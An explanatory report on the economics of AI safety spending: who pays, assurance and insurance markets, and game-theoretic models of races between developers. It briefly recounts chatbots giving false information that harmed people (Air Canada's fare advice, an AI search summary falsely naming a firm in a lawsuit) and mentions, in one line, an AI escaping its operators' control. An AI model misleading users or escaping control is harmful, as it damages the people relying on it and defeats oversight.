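# Investment in AI safety: what the market pays for, and whether it makes AI systems safer

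## What counts as AI safety spending, and who pays for it

AI safety spending is money that goes to finding, reducing or monitoring harm from AI systems. It pays for tests of a model before release, software that monitors the model in use, audits and certificates, and research into why models behave in unintended ways. AI companies, their customers, venture investors, donors and governments all pay for some of it. People who study AI policy disagree about how much of this work the market will pay for on its own. A business that loses money when its AI system fails has a reason to buy a better one. But AI systems can also harm people who didn't buy them, and it is much less clear who will pay to protect those people.

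### One airline's customer-service agent

Customers of Cebu Pacific, a Philippine airline, first talk to Charlie, an AI agent that answers travel questions in languages such as English and Tagalog and hands urgent cases to staff. Charlie runs on software from Ada, which sells customer-service agents to businesses. According to Ada's *Trust and safety*, the company uses language models from vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. So at least three firms help produce an answer about a cancelled flight, and each has costs that could count as safety spending.

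The first company to pay for safety work is the provider, which develops a general AI model and sells access to it. Before any airline uses the model, the provider pays for safety fine-tuning (extra training meant to make the model less likely to cause harm) and for red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers, looking for inputs that make the model misbehave. An airline's bill probably doesn't list this work separately. The provider has to recover the cost through the price of access, and Cebu Pacific pays a small share of it through Ada.

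A deployer is a company that uses a provider's model in its own products or operations. Ada and Cebu Pacific are both deployers, and they split the work. Ada compares new models on accuracy, safety, speed and cost before adopting one, releases updates in stages so that it can undo them, and blocks any reply that the airline's approved sources don't support. It also restricts who can open which records, and it logs conversations for later inspection. The airline's cost is mostly staff time. *The future of travel CX is taking off in APAC* (Fox, 2025) describes a small customer-care team that is responsible for Charlie's performance and meets daily to review the cases Charlie passed to humans. Fox writes for Ada's blog, so both accounts come from the firm selling the product, which makes them decent evidence of what kinds of work people pay for but poor evidence of how well the work goes.

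Ada also holds a certificate under AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Under an arrangement that the audit firm Schellman (2026) announced in February, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman, as the outside auditor, gathers evidence and writes the report. The tests check for false answers, data leaks, unsafe tool use and harmful output, among other things.

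The supplier of the AI system, not the airline that will rely on the certificate, pays for certification and chooses the auditor. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this to credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also sells insurance on the agents it certifies, which its founders present as a counterweight because a lax certificate would cost AIUC money. Ada helped shape AIUC-1 before earning the certificate.

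An airline can also buy insurance. The start-up Armilla sells a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal fees and damages when a chatbot's errors lead to a lawsuit. According to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), the policy pays only if the chatbot performs worse than initially expected. A premium by itself only moves a loss from one firm to another. The insurer's inspection of the model might make the chatbot safer, so only the inspection should count as safety spending.

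### What to count

Much of the money in Charlie's case has more than one purpose. The daily reviews catch rude and useless answers as well as harmful ones, and Cebu Pacific would presumably hold the reviews even if harmful answers were not a concern. Ada's SOC 2 certificate, a general attestation that a company looks after its customers' data, would be worth having even if Ada used no AI.

The biggest problem in deciding what counts as AI safety spending is whether to include AI security, the protection of AI systems and the data they handle against attack, leakage and misuse. Ada's access controls are security measures, as are its agreements that model vendors will not keep customers' data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research that over 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguishes safety from security. Its glossary defines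 a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and a secure system as one that resists technical interference such as cyberattacks. An agent that is secure against hackers may still give a passenger bad advice. Totals for AI safety spending often include security anyway, so they can be large even when little of the money goes to work on how models behave.

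Assurance means checking an AI system or its maker and reporting the result to someone who relies on it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts checks by developers and deployers as assurance, as well as checks by outside firms. Disclosure is the information that a supplier publishes or hands over about its own system, such as the security test summaries that Ada makes available to customers. Readers have to take the supplier's word for it unless someone else has checked. Outside assurance firms also depend on disclosure, and they told the UK government that they often cannot get the information they need, partly because clients guard commercial secrets.

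A figure for AI safety spending means very little without a list of the activities it covers, because published totals can be very broad. The consultancy PUBLIC produces a regular survey of "safety tech" for an investment firm, Paladin Capital Group. The latest edition, *The International State of Safety Tech 2025* (2025), extended its subject to AI safety, security and assurance, as well as identity checks, fraud prevention and the safety of machinery under computer control. That scope is sensible for an investor looking for companies to back, but far too wide for someone who wants to know how much money goes into stopping AI models from doing dangerous things.

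Safety spending is also easy to double count. Ada pays for its audits with money from customers such as Cebu Pacific, and a start-up may pay its testers with investors' money one year and customers' fees the next. Adding up all these payments counts the same test two or three times.

### Five sources of money

Developers pay from their own budgets for the training and testing that no customer orders separately. They fund this work to make models that businesses will buy and regulators will tolerate, and some say they also want to prevent a catastrophe. Shareholders may see this spending as a drag on the business. Before Anthropic's planned share listing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how the company makes money from its most capable models. After a close reading of the October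 filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is one critic's view of how Anthropic presents its safety work to shareholders, and it is weak evidence of how much the company spends.

Customers want to lose less money and to get the product into use, and the second motive may well be stronger. Ada's sales pitch is that corporate AI projects stall because people stop trusting the technology, and rarely because it fails. Schellman likewise says that one-off risk reviews slow down purchasing departments. If they are right, a certificate is worth paying for because it saves time, whether or not it makes the agent safer.

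Venture investors back start-ups that sell safety to other companies, such as AIUC and Armilla. In *Annual Report Finds 14% Year-on-Year Increase*, Paladin Capital Group's statement about an earlier edition of the safety-tech survey, the firm's chief investment officer, Chris Steed, cited both a responsibility to protect people online and the "vast opportunities" for private investors. Because venture funds need a return, they have to look for problems that some customer will pay to solve, and some dangerous problems have no such customer.

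Donors, mostly foundations and wealthy individuals, want to reduce the risk and ask for no financial return, so they can fund work that has no buyer, such as research that is free to read and use. How much they give depends on the wealth and beliefs of a fairly small group of people, so it won't necessarily rise as more companies deploy AI.

Governments want both to protect the public and to promote economic growth. In its roadmap, the UK government expects assurance to raise confidence in AI, which should increase adoption and make the country richer. The roadmap also sets up a fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable systems. These aims are compatible when checks find no problems, but harder to reconcile when an honest result would slow adoption.

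### Three kinds of harm

How much a buyer will pay for a safeguard depends on how much of the loss it prevents would fall on the buyer. Suppose the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of some harm by *d*, the harm would cost society *L* in total, and the buyer would bear a share *s* of that cost. The safeguard is worth *d* × *L* a year to society, but a buyer that counts only its own losses will pay at most *d* × *s* × *L* a year.

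**Loss to the buyer.** If Charlie leaked Cebu Pacific's booking records or handed out refunds at random, the airline would bear much of the cost. Here *s* is close to 1, and the airline has a reason to pay for protection even if no law requires it. Most of the spending in Charlie's case protects against this kind of loss.

Some external harm, meaning harm to people who neither sell nor buy the AI system, can be traced to a firm. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and it refused the refund. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own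 actions. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Moffatt had neither sold nor bought the chatbot, so the loss was at first an external harm. The ruling made the airline liable for it, which in the terms above raised *s*. This took a screenshot and months of emails, and the ruling came fifteen months after the flight. Passengers who give up earlier bear the loss themselves.

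The victim may have no dealings with the deployer. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* recounts how Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, sued Google after an AI-written summary in its search results falsely named the company as a defendant in a lawsuit and a customer cancelled a contract. Wolf River knew whom to sue, but other victims may not. Airlines can be outsiders too. In November 2026 United barred AI agents from booking flights on travellers' behalf, citing security risks, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. United could protect itself because it controls its own booking system, but most outsiders have no similar way to keep AI agents out.

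Harm often can't be traced to the firm responsible. Bengio and colleagues observe that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of their examples is AI-generated sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, which causes the victim psychological and social harm that the price of the tool doesn't reflect. If the victim can't find a firm to hold responsible, *s* stays near zero however good the law is.

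**Some harms are too large for any firm to pay for.** Even under perfect liability, bankruptcy caps a company's losses at what it is worth, so the company has too little reason to prevent larger harms. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could cause an accident that would cost the world $100 billion. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 million a year to the world but at most $1 million to the company. The largest AI developers are worth far more than $1 billion, but the harms at issue are also far larger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its listing document that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

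Large-scale harm may also come from an ordinary fault. Bengio and colleagues note that applications in health care, finance, education and other fields rely on a few models, so one fault can affect all of them at once.

Buyers have even less incentive to pay for reducing catastrophic risk. An airline that paid extra for a model less likely to contribute to a catastrophe would bear the whole extra cost but share the benefit with everyone, including rival airlines that bought a cheaper model. Certificates for business buyers may also put less weight on such risks. Zeltser warns that a supplier can meet some requirements in AIUC-1's sections on safety and society with documents alone.

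### Three views and five questions

One view is that customers will pay for safety because unreliable systems cost them money, so suppliers with safer products win the business and spending on safety grows with sales. A second view is that competition leaves safety underfunded, because buyers pay only to prevent harm to themselves and developers that stop to test fall behind those that don't. A third view is that insurance and liability can correct the market, because courts can make firms pay for harm to third parties and insurers can set premiums and conditions that reflect that liability.

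These views part on five questions of fact:

1. Does safety spending keep up as AI becomes more capable and more widely used?
2. Do business buyers ask their suppliers about anything beyond their own data, costs and legal exposure?
3. Can a buyer tell a safer system from a less safe one before signing the contract?
4. Do developers build and release models more carefully when customers, investors and insurers press them to?
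5. How much of the demand for safety comes from government rules and government purchasing, and would shrink without them?

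## The case that customers will pay for safer AI

People who expect the market to fund AI safety think most cases are like that of Cebu Pacific, an airline that would itself pay for its chatbot's worst mistakes. They argue that the faults that make an AI system dangerous usually make it a bad product too, so customers have reason to choose the safer supplier even if they don't care about strangers.

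### Trust as a condition of sale

Assurance firms argue most directly that customers will pay for safer AI, and some have invested on that basis. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies industrial equipment, has a venture arm that invests in start-ups working on trust in AI. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* puts the failure rate of industrial AI pilots at 95% and, like Ada, attributes this to a lack of trust. For example, a power company might try an AI system on one turbine but refuse to install it on its other two hundred until someone shows that it is safe. A supplier that could show this would make two hundred more sales, which could pay for a lot of testing.

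DNV's announcement gives no source for the 95% figure, and pilots fail for many other reasons; sometimes the system doesn't save money. DNV also sells the remedy. Its investments are somewhat better evidence than its statistics, because the firm loses money if the theory is wrong.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). It describes assurance as a "derivative product", meaning that companies will buy more checking as they use more AI. DSIT estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. That figure covers advice and training as well as technical tests, and 225 of the firms were AI developers.

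DSIT's findings on who buys assurance fit the theory fairly well. Demand was most developed in risk-sensitive industries that already pay for other checks. The specialist firms' main customers were in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where a mistake can be very expensive for the company that makes it.

But most buyers wanted to protect their reputations, and DSIT thought they might be overlooking other risks. DSIT's research also found that people worry about a limited range of harms, so companies can't tell clearly from their purchases which risks to reduce. A company protecting its reputation will work on the harms its customers hear and care about.

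### The race to the top

Anthropic makes a more ambitious claim. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes co-founder Jack Clark on the company's essential bet: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money." Chief executive Dario Amodei adds that a safer company can lead its rivals to become safer too, which he calls a "race to the top".

The argument is roughly that if Anthropic publicly adopts a safeguard and keeps winning business, rivals can no longer say that the safeguard is unaffordable, and customers, recruits and regulators will start asking them why they don't have it. The rivals would then copy it, and Anthropic would lose its advantage and have to find another safeguard to stand out.

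Amodei's main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's pledge not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had "often caused the other companies to follow us", then added "Not always" (transcript in The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He wrote in a 2026 essay that Anthropic's peers had come around to public policy positions that Anthropic had held for years. That September, the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined him in calling for slower AI development to leave room for safety work (The Business Times, *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, 2026).

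This is decent evidence that AI companies copy each other's policies, but much weaker evidence that customers cause the copying, because governments and the companies' own staff were also pressing for such policies. Publishing a policy is also far cheaper than following it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that these voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive."

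The call for a slowdown fits the theory badly, because companies that expected customers to reward caution would have little need to ask for it jointly. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause in February 2026, and Mowshowitz concludes from its listing document that it will now slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. If that is right, Anthropic is waiting for its rivals to act and can't lead them towards caution.

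Clark's half of the argument, that safety sells, has better support. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety tests supported their view. The account comes from an executive at Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic, but it describes buyers asking for a safer model without prompting from a regulator. By the middle of 2025, Anthropic was earning slightly more than OpenAI from selling businesses access to its models, $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion.

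Kahn himself attributes these sales mostly to performance. Claude was better than its rivals at tasks that businesses cared about, above all writing code, and customers would pay extra for even a small gain in accuracy. The design-software company Figma chose Claude for one of its products because Claude wrote good code.

Anthropic replies that reliability and safety are nearly the same thing. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, says many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked. This overlap is the best part of the case. Research into why models ignore instructions or make things up is useful both to a bank and to anyone worried about a much more powerful model ignoring instructions. Even a safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bioweapon has some commercial value, because no bank wants the bad publicity if its chatbot does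 so.

Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives a developer healthier incentives than selling to consumers. A company that depends on advertising gains when people use its product compulsively. An airline that pays for an AI customer-service agent wants passengers to get an answer and leave.

Even so, Anthropic's founders don't seem to believe that safety is always profitable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Amodei told Perrigo that this structure helps the company do the right thing when something "affects people outside the market transaction who didn't consent". This structure would be unnecessary if customers paid for every safeguard worth having.

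Anthropic's early history supports the same conclusion. The company had finished training the first Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Its reputation for caution may have since helped it recover some of that money. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Talk of an "obsession with safety" didn't scare investors away, though they may have been attracted by the company's growth.

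Anthropic has a second defence of its strategy, which people often confuse with the first. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the document that sets out Claude's values, which says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. That could be true even if no customer paid for safety, so it doesn't help to settle what the market will fund.

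### One provider and several deployers

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people with something to sell. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead works out mathematically how much a group of firms would invest in safety if they cared only about profit.

One provider sells access to an AI model to several deployers, which compete for the same customers. The AI model makes each deployer's business cheaper to run, but it sometimes causes an accident that costs the deployer money through a damaged reputation or a fine. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which is not far from what happened at Air Canada. More safety training makes accidents rarer, and both the provider and the deployers can pay for it. The firms move in this order:

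1. The provider decides how much safety training to do. Every deployer will benefit from it.
2. The provider bargains with each deployer over the access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Each firm looks ahead to the later steps. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more in step 4. It will therefore pay for training in step 3 and accept a higher fee in step 2 if the provider has already done some of the work. The provider profits from safety even though accidents cost it nothing directly. This is fairly close to Clark's bet, but without the altruism.

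To decide how much training to buy, a deployer weighs the price of more safety data against the accidents that the data would prevent. If the provider supplies little, the total amount of safety data behind the deployer's model comes to

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where

- *k* is that total, in units of training data;
- *b* is what accidents cost the deployer per sale when the model has only one unit of safety data behind it;
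- *β* is how quickly more data makes accidents rarer (with *β* = 1, doubling the data halves their cost);
- *A* is how much profit the deployer loses if its cost per sale rises by one dollar;
- *λ* is the price the deployer pays for one unit of data.

The formula comes from minimising the sum of the deployer's accident losses and data costs. With *k* units of data, accidents reduce the deployer's profit by *Ab*/*k*^*β*, and the data costs *λk*. The deployer keeps buying data until one more unit would cost as much as it saves.

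Companies have faced a similar decision about computer security for decades. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a firm should spend to prevent breaches, and one of their equations for the risk of a breach has the same form as Tsoy's equation for accidents. Their best-known result is that, for the kinds of risk they studied, a firm should spend at most about 37% of the loss it would expect without that spending. Tsoy adds competitors and a supplier to Gordon and Loeb's single firm, which makes it possible to study how the structure of the market affects spending.

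The formula implies that accidents can increase even when safety spending grows with sales. Suppose *β* = 1 and the number of customers quadruples. *A* also quadruples, but *k* depends on the square root of *A*, so it only doubles. Each sale is half as likely to cause an accident, but there are four times as many sales, so the total number of accidents doubles. Safety spending rises, but its share of sales falls by half.

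### A worked example

Suppose there are four deployers, with *β* = 1, *b* = 0.02, *A* = 5,000,000 and *λ* = 10. At these values, accidents would cost a deployer two cents per sale if there were almost no safety training. Tsoy uses *γ* to measure how similar the deployers' products are. It runs from 0 (customers see no connection between the products) to 1 (customers will readily swap one for another), and is 0.5 in this example.

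Multiplying *b* by *A* gives 100,000, dividing by *λ* gives 10,000, and the square root is 100, so each deployer's model ends up with 100 units of safety data. If the deployer buys all of it, it spends $1,000 on data and loses another $1,000 to accidents. At 50 units it would save $500 on data but lose $1,000 more to accidents, and at 200 units the extra data would cost more than it saved. The $1,000 spent on data is far below Gordon and Loeb's ceiling, which is about $37,000 here.

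Whether 100 units is a good result depends on whose gains count. Tsoy compares it with the level that would maximise the joint profit of the provider and all the deployers, and with the level that would maximise "market welfare", which also includes customers' gains from better prices and more choice.

| Whose gains count | Gain from a one-dollar cut in one deployer's cost per sale | Units of safety data |
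|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own | 5,000,000 | 100 |
| The whole industry's | 2,500,000 | about 71 |
| The industry's and its customers' | 5,625,000 | about 106 |

In this example, competition among the four deployers raises safety spending, whereas people usually fear that competition will lower it. A deployer with fewer accidents and lower costs takes business from the other three, and half of its gain comes out of their profits. The industry as a whole gains nothing from that half, so if the four deployers could agree on a level of safety, they would choose about 71 units, which is less than they buy when they compete.

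Customers gain when competition brings costs down, so the best level for the whole market is higher, about 106 units. The four deployers come close to that level without outside pressure. They would exceed it if their products were more alike, with *γ* above two-thirds.

But adding competitors can also reduce safety. With eight deployers and the same number of consumers, each deployer has less business to protect, and the level of safety falls from 100 units to about 82. Rivalry makes deployers buy more safety than they would if they decided together, but it also leaves them with less profit to spend.

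### What the provider leaves undone

The provider pays $1 for a unit of safety data and a deployer pays $10, but the provider's data is less relevant to any one deployer's business. Tsoy models this with *ρ*, the transferability of the provider's data, so that *n* units from the provider are worth *n*^*ρ* of a deployer's own units. With *ρ* = 0.5, 100 units from the provider are worth 10 of a deployer's own, but they benefit all four deployers at once.

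Suppose the provider has already supplied 100 units. One more would cost it $1 and save each of the four deployers about 50 cents of training, or $2 in total. But the provider can recover its costs only through the access fee, which it negotiates with the deployers. If both sides have equal bargaining power (0.5 each), the provider gets back half of what the deployers save, which is $1. That only covers its cost, so it stops at 100 units. The industry as a whole would benefit from continuing to 400 units, where the deployers' combined saving from one more unit falls to $1.

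The deployers make up the difference. Each adds 90 units when the provider supplies 100, and would add 80 if the provider supplied 400, so their models end up with the equivalent of 100 units either way. Together, the provider and deployers spend about $3,700 instead of $3,600, so the provider's underinvestment wastes a little money but doesn't make anyone less safe.

The same arithmetic is less comforting for a provider that wants to do more than the market demands. If it spent more out of conscience, the deployers would cut their own spending to match, and it would have to supply more than 10,000 units before any customer had a safer chatbot. In Tsoy's model, a conscientious provider mostly saves its customers money. It can make systems safer only by supplying so much that the deployers stop contributing, which it may well do if it serves enough of them. In the example this happens at 23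 deployers, but by then each model has only about 56 units of safety data behind it.

The type of fee also matters. These figures are for a subscription, where the deployer covers the running costs and pays a lump sum on top. If the provider instead charged a margin on every use, the fee would discourage sales, and the provider would supply about 77 units rather than 100. The deployers would again make up the difference.

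Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. Deployers would pay lower fees, because they could threaten to leave, but the amount of safety would stay the same. Whether this should reassure people worried about competition between AI developers depends on how deployers choose a provider. In the simplest version, they end up with one at random, so a provider that invests more in safety wins no extra business. A race to the top can't happen in that version, so the result is not evidence for or against Amodei's theory.

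### What the model leaves out

Tsoy excludes catastrophic harm. The equations describe errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become steadily rarer as developers add training data. There is no reason to expect the same pattern for catastrophic failures, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon or escaping its operators' control. The equations also don't account for a company going bankrupt before it has paid for the damage.

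Accidents also have to cost the deployer money. In the terms of the first section, *b* includes only the share *s* of the harm that falls on the buyer. If the deployers in the example bore only a quarter of their accident costs because most victims never complained, *b* would fall to 0.005 and the safety data behind each model would fall by half, to 50 units. If they bore none of the costs, they would buy no safety data.

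Market welfare doesn't count the direct harm that accidents do to customers either, so the 106 units in the table are too few if anyone is hurt and not compensated. Tsoy shows in an appendix how to add this harm. If each accident hurt customers as much as it cost the deployer, and training could prevent all of that harm, the best level would be about 141 units, but the deployers would still choose 100.

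Another appendix makes the provider liable for accidents. If a court simply moves part of the existing liability from the deployers to the provider, safety stays the same, because the provider raises its fees to recover the cost. New liability does increase safety when training can prevent most of the accidents. (Tsoy's results on regulation also allow for subsidies to the provider, which could bring it closer to 400 units.)

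The main results assume that all deployers are identical. In an extension where their costs differ, each buys safety according to its own losses, so a company with little reputation to lose would buy less than an established airline. This result requires the differences to be small. Tsoy also assumes throughout that AI gives a deployer only a modest cost advantage, too small to drive a rival out of business. That seems reasonable for customer-service chatbots in 2026, but much less so for an industry where the first company with a powerful new system could take most of the market.

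Deployers in the model also know exactly how much a given amount of training reduces their accidents. If they couldn't tell a well-trained AI system from a badly trained one, they would have no reason to pay more for it, and the provider would lose its only reason to invest.

Finally, safety work takes no time. The provider pays for data, but no competitor releases a product while the provider is collecting it. Anthropic's extra testing in 2022 would have cost it only what it spent on the tests.

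## The case that competition leaves safety underfunded

In Tsoy's model, companies pay for their own accidents and can't get ahead by skipping safety work. People who expect the market to underfund safety think both assumptions fail for the most powerful AI systems. Much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders, whom no customer pays to protect. And if the first company to release a better model wins the market, a company that delays its release for testing may lose to a competitor.

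### A safeguard that nobody buys

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents losses of 6 to the company that buys the AI system and 20 to outsiders. It is worth having because it prevents 26 of harm in total. But the buyer would spend 10 to save 6, so it declines, even if it knows exactly how well the safeguard works. The buyer's share of the harm, *s*, is 6/26, or about 23%. It would buy the safeguard only if courts, regulators or public anger raised that share above 10/26, or about 38%.

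A company with no rivals would also decline to buy the safeguard. Competition makes things harder for a company that wants to buy it anyway, because that company takes on a net cost of 4 that its rivals avoid. In principle, the outsiders could pay that 4 and still gain 16. But they would first have to learn about the risk, find one another and agree on who pays, and each would rather let the others pay.

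*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses facial recognition as a real case. Microsoft warned that its customers or governments could use the technology to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech. A company might prefer to sell a version that resists such misuse, but if the law doesn't hold it liable for the misuse, the safeguards may cost more than they earn. Microsoft asked for regulation that would make every company invest in safeguards.

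Bengio and colleagues call uncounted harm of this kind a typical market failure. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that governments that see AI as strategically important may face the same pressure when they compete with other countries. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long run. These claims mostly summarize what researchers expect and don't measure how much testing competition has prevented.

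Judging whether safety is underfunded also requires a benchmark. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death, about $100,000 per person for a 1% risk. In most of its scenarios, a country could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States) on reducing AI risk, even if it placed no value on future generations. The justified amount depends heavily on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody knows.

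### A race to build the first powerful AI

Skipping safety can pay even when the company that does it would suffer the disaster itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed this with a simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
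3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which the model represents as enmity, *e*. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

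Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*μ*, and winning is worth more to it than losing by *e* times its safety level. But it also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

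safety level = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would be twice as well off if they both chose complete safety, since each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster, but a team that did so alone would be worse off. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers it to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

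Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the chance from 50% to 67%. The stronger team can take precautions only up to the size of its lead without falling behind, and the lead is often small.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that each team makes one decision and that the winner of a single race takes everything. Real developers release a new AI system every few months and can change course when they see what their rivals are doing.

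### One round of a repeated race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round a firm either follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them and risks an accident that wipes out its earnings. The payoffs below are for the simpler version of the game in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020).

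In a simple example, two firms compete for a single round in a market worth 4, which they share in proportion to their speed. Safety costs a firm 1. An unsafe firm is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*, here 0.55.

- If both are safe, each gets half the market and pays for safety, which leaves 1.
- If both are unsafe, each gets 2 but keeps it only 45% of the time, so it expects 0.9.
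- If only one is unsafe, its speed gives it 60% of the market, or 2.4, and it expects to keep 1.08. The safe firm gets 1.6 and pays 1 for safety, which leaves 0.6.

| A firm's expected payoff | Its rival is safe | Its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| The firm is unsafe | 1.08 | 0.9 |

Each firm does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. So both choose to be unsafe and get 0.9 each, instead of the 1 they would each get if both were safe.

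This trap exists only for values of *p* from 0.50 to 0.58. If accidents are less likely than that, the two firms gain from being unsafe together. If they are more likely, a firm with a safe rival prefers to stay safe too. A range that narrow wouldn't be much of a worry, but adding a prize for winning widens it. If the faster firm also receives a prize of 4, which the firms split in a tie, the trap runs from 0.25 to 0.53. It then includes risks that both firms would have gained from taking together without the prize, because each now has more to lose in an accident.

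In Han and colleagues' full game, simulated firms copy whichever strategy earns the most. When the final prize is large and close, the trap covers values of *p* from 0.33 to 0.78. When the prize is distant, earnings in each round matter more, and safe strategies can take over. In short races, starting out safe and then copying rivals' moves doesn't help much, because one unsafe move at the start may decide the winner.

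They call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where everyone is supposedly better off if firms ignore safety, but "everyone" includes only the firms in the race. Suppose *p* is 0.4 in the round without a prize, so that two unsafe firms expect 1.2 each instead of 1. If each accident also costs outsiders 2, the expected harm is 0.8 per firm, and society gets only 0.4 from each firm's work. An agreement between the firms wouldn't solve this, since neither would want one.

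### People playing the game

Real people don't always behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and had each run a company in a race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

A safe move took a company forward one step and an unsafe move took it forward one and a half. Participants also earned money in each round, on the same scale as above but before any accident. Each earned 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were level. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with its share of unsafe moves to a maximum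 of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The results did not support either of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, which the researchers had measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played. (The researchers added the 10% condition later.)

The first result looks odd because mutual safety was worth so much. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two participants who always played safe would each end up with 59, while two who never did would each expect about 7 in the 90% condition. But a participant facing a consistently safe rival could play unsafe just once and win the whole prize by half a step, with only a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected payoff of about 99. Even the highest risk left a strong temptation to play unsafe occasionally,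 which may be why the level of risk made so little difference.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations and found that the most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. Among participants who were level with their rivals and had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that they would play unsafe next. People who started with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe moves later.

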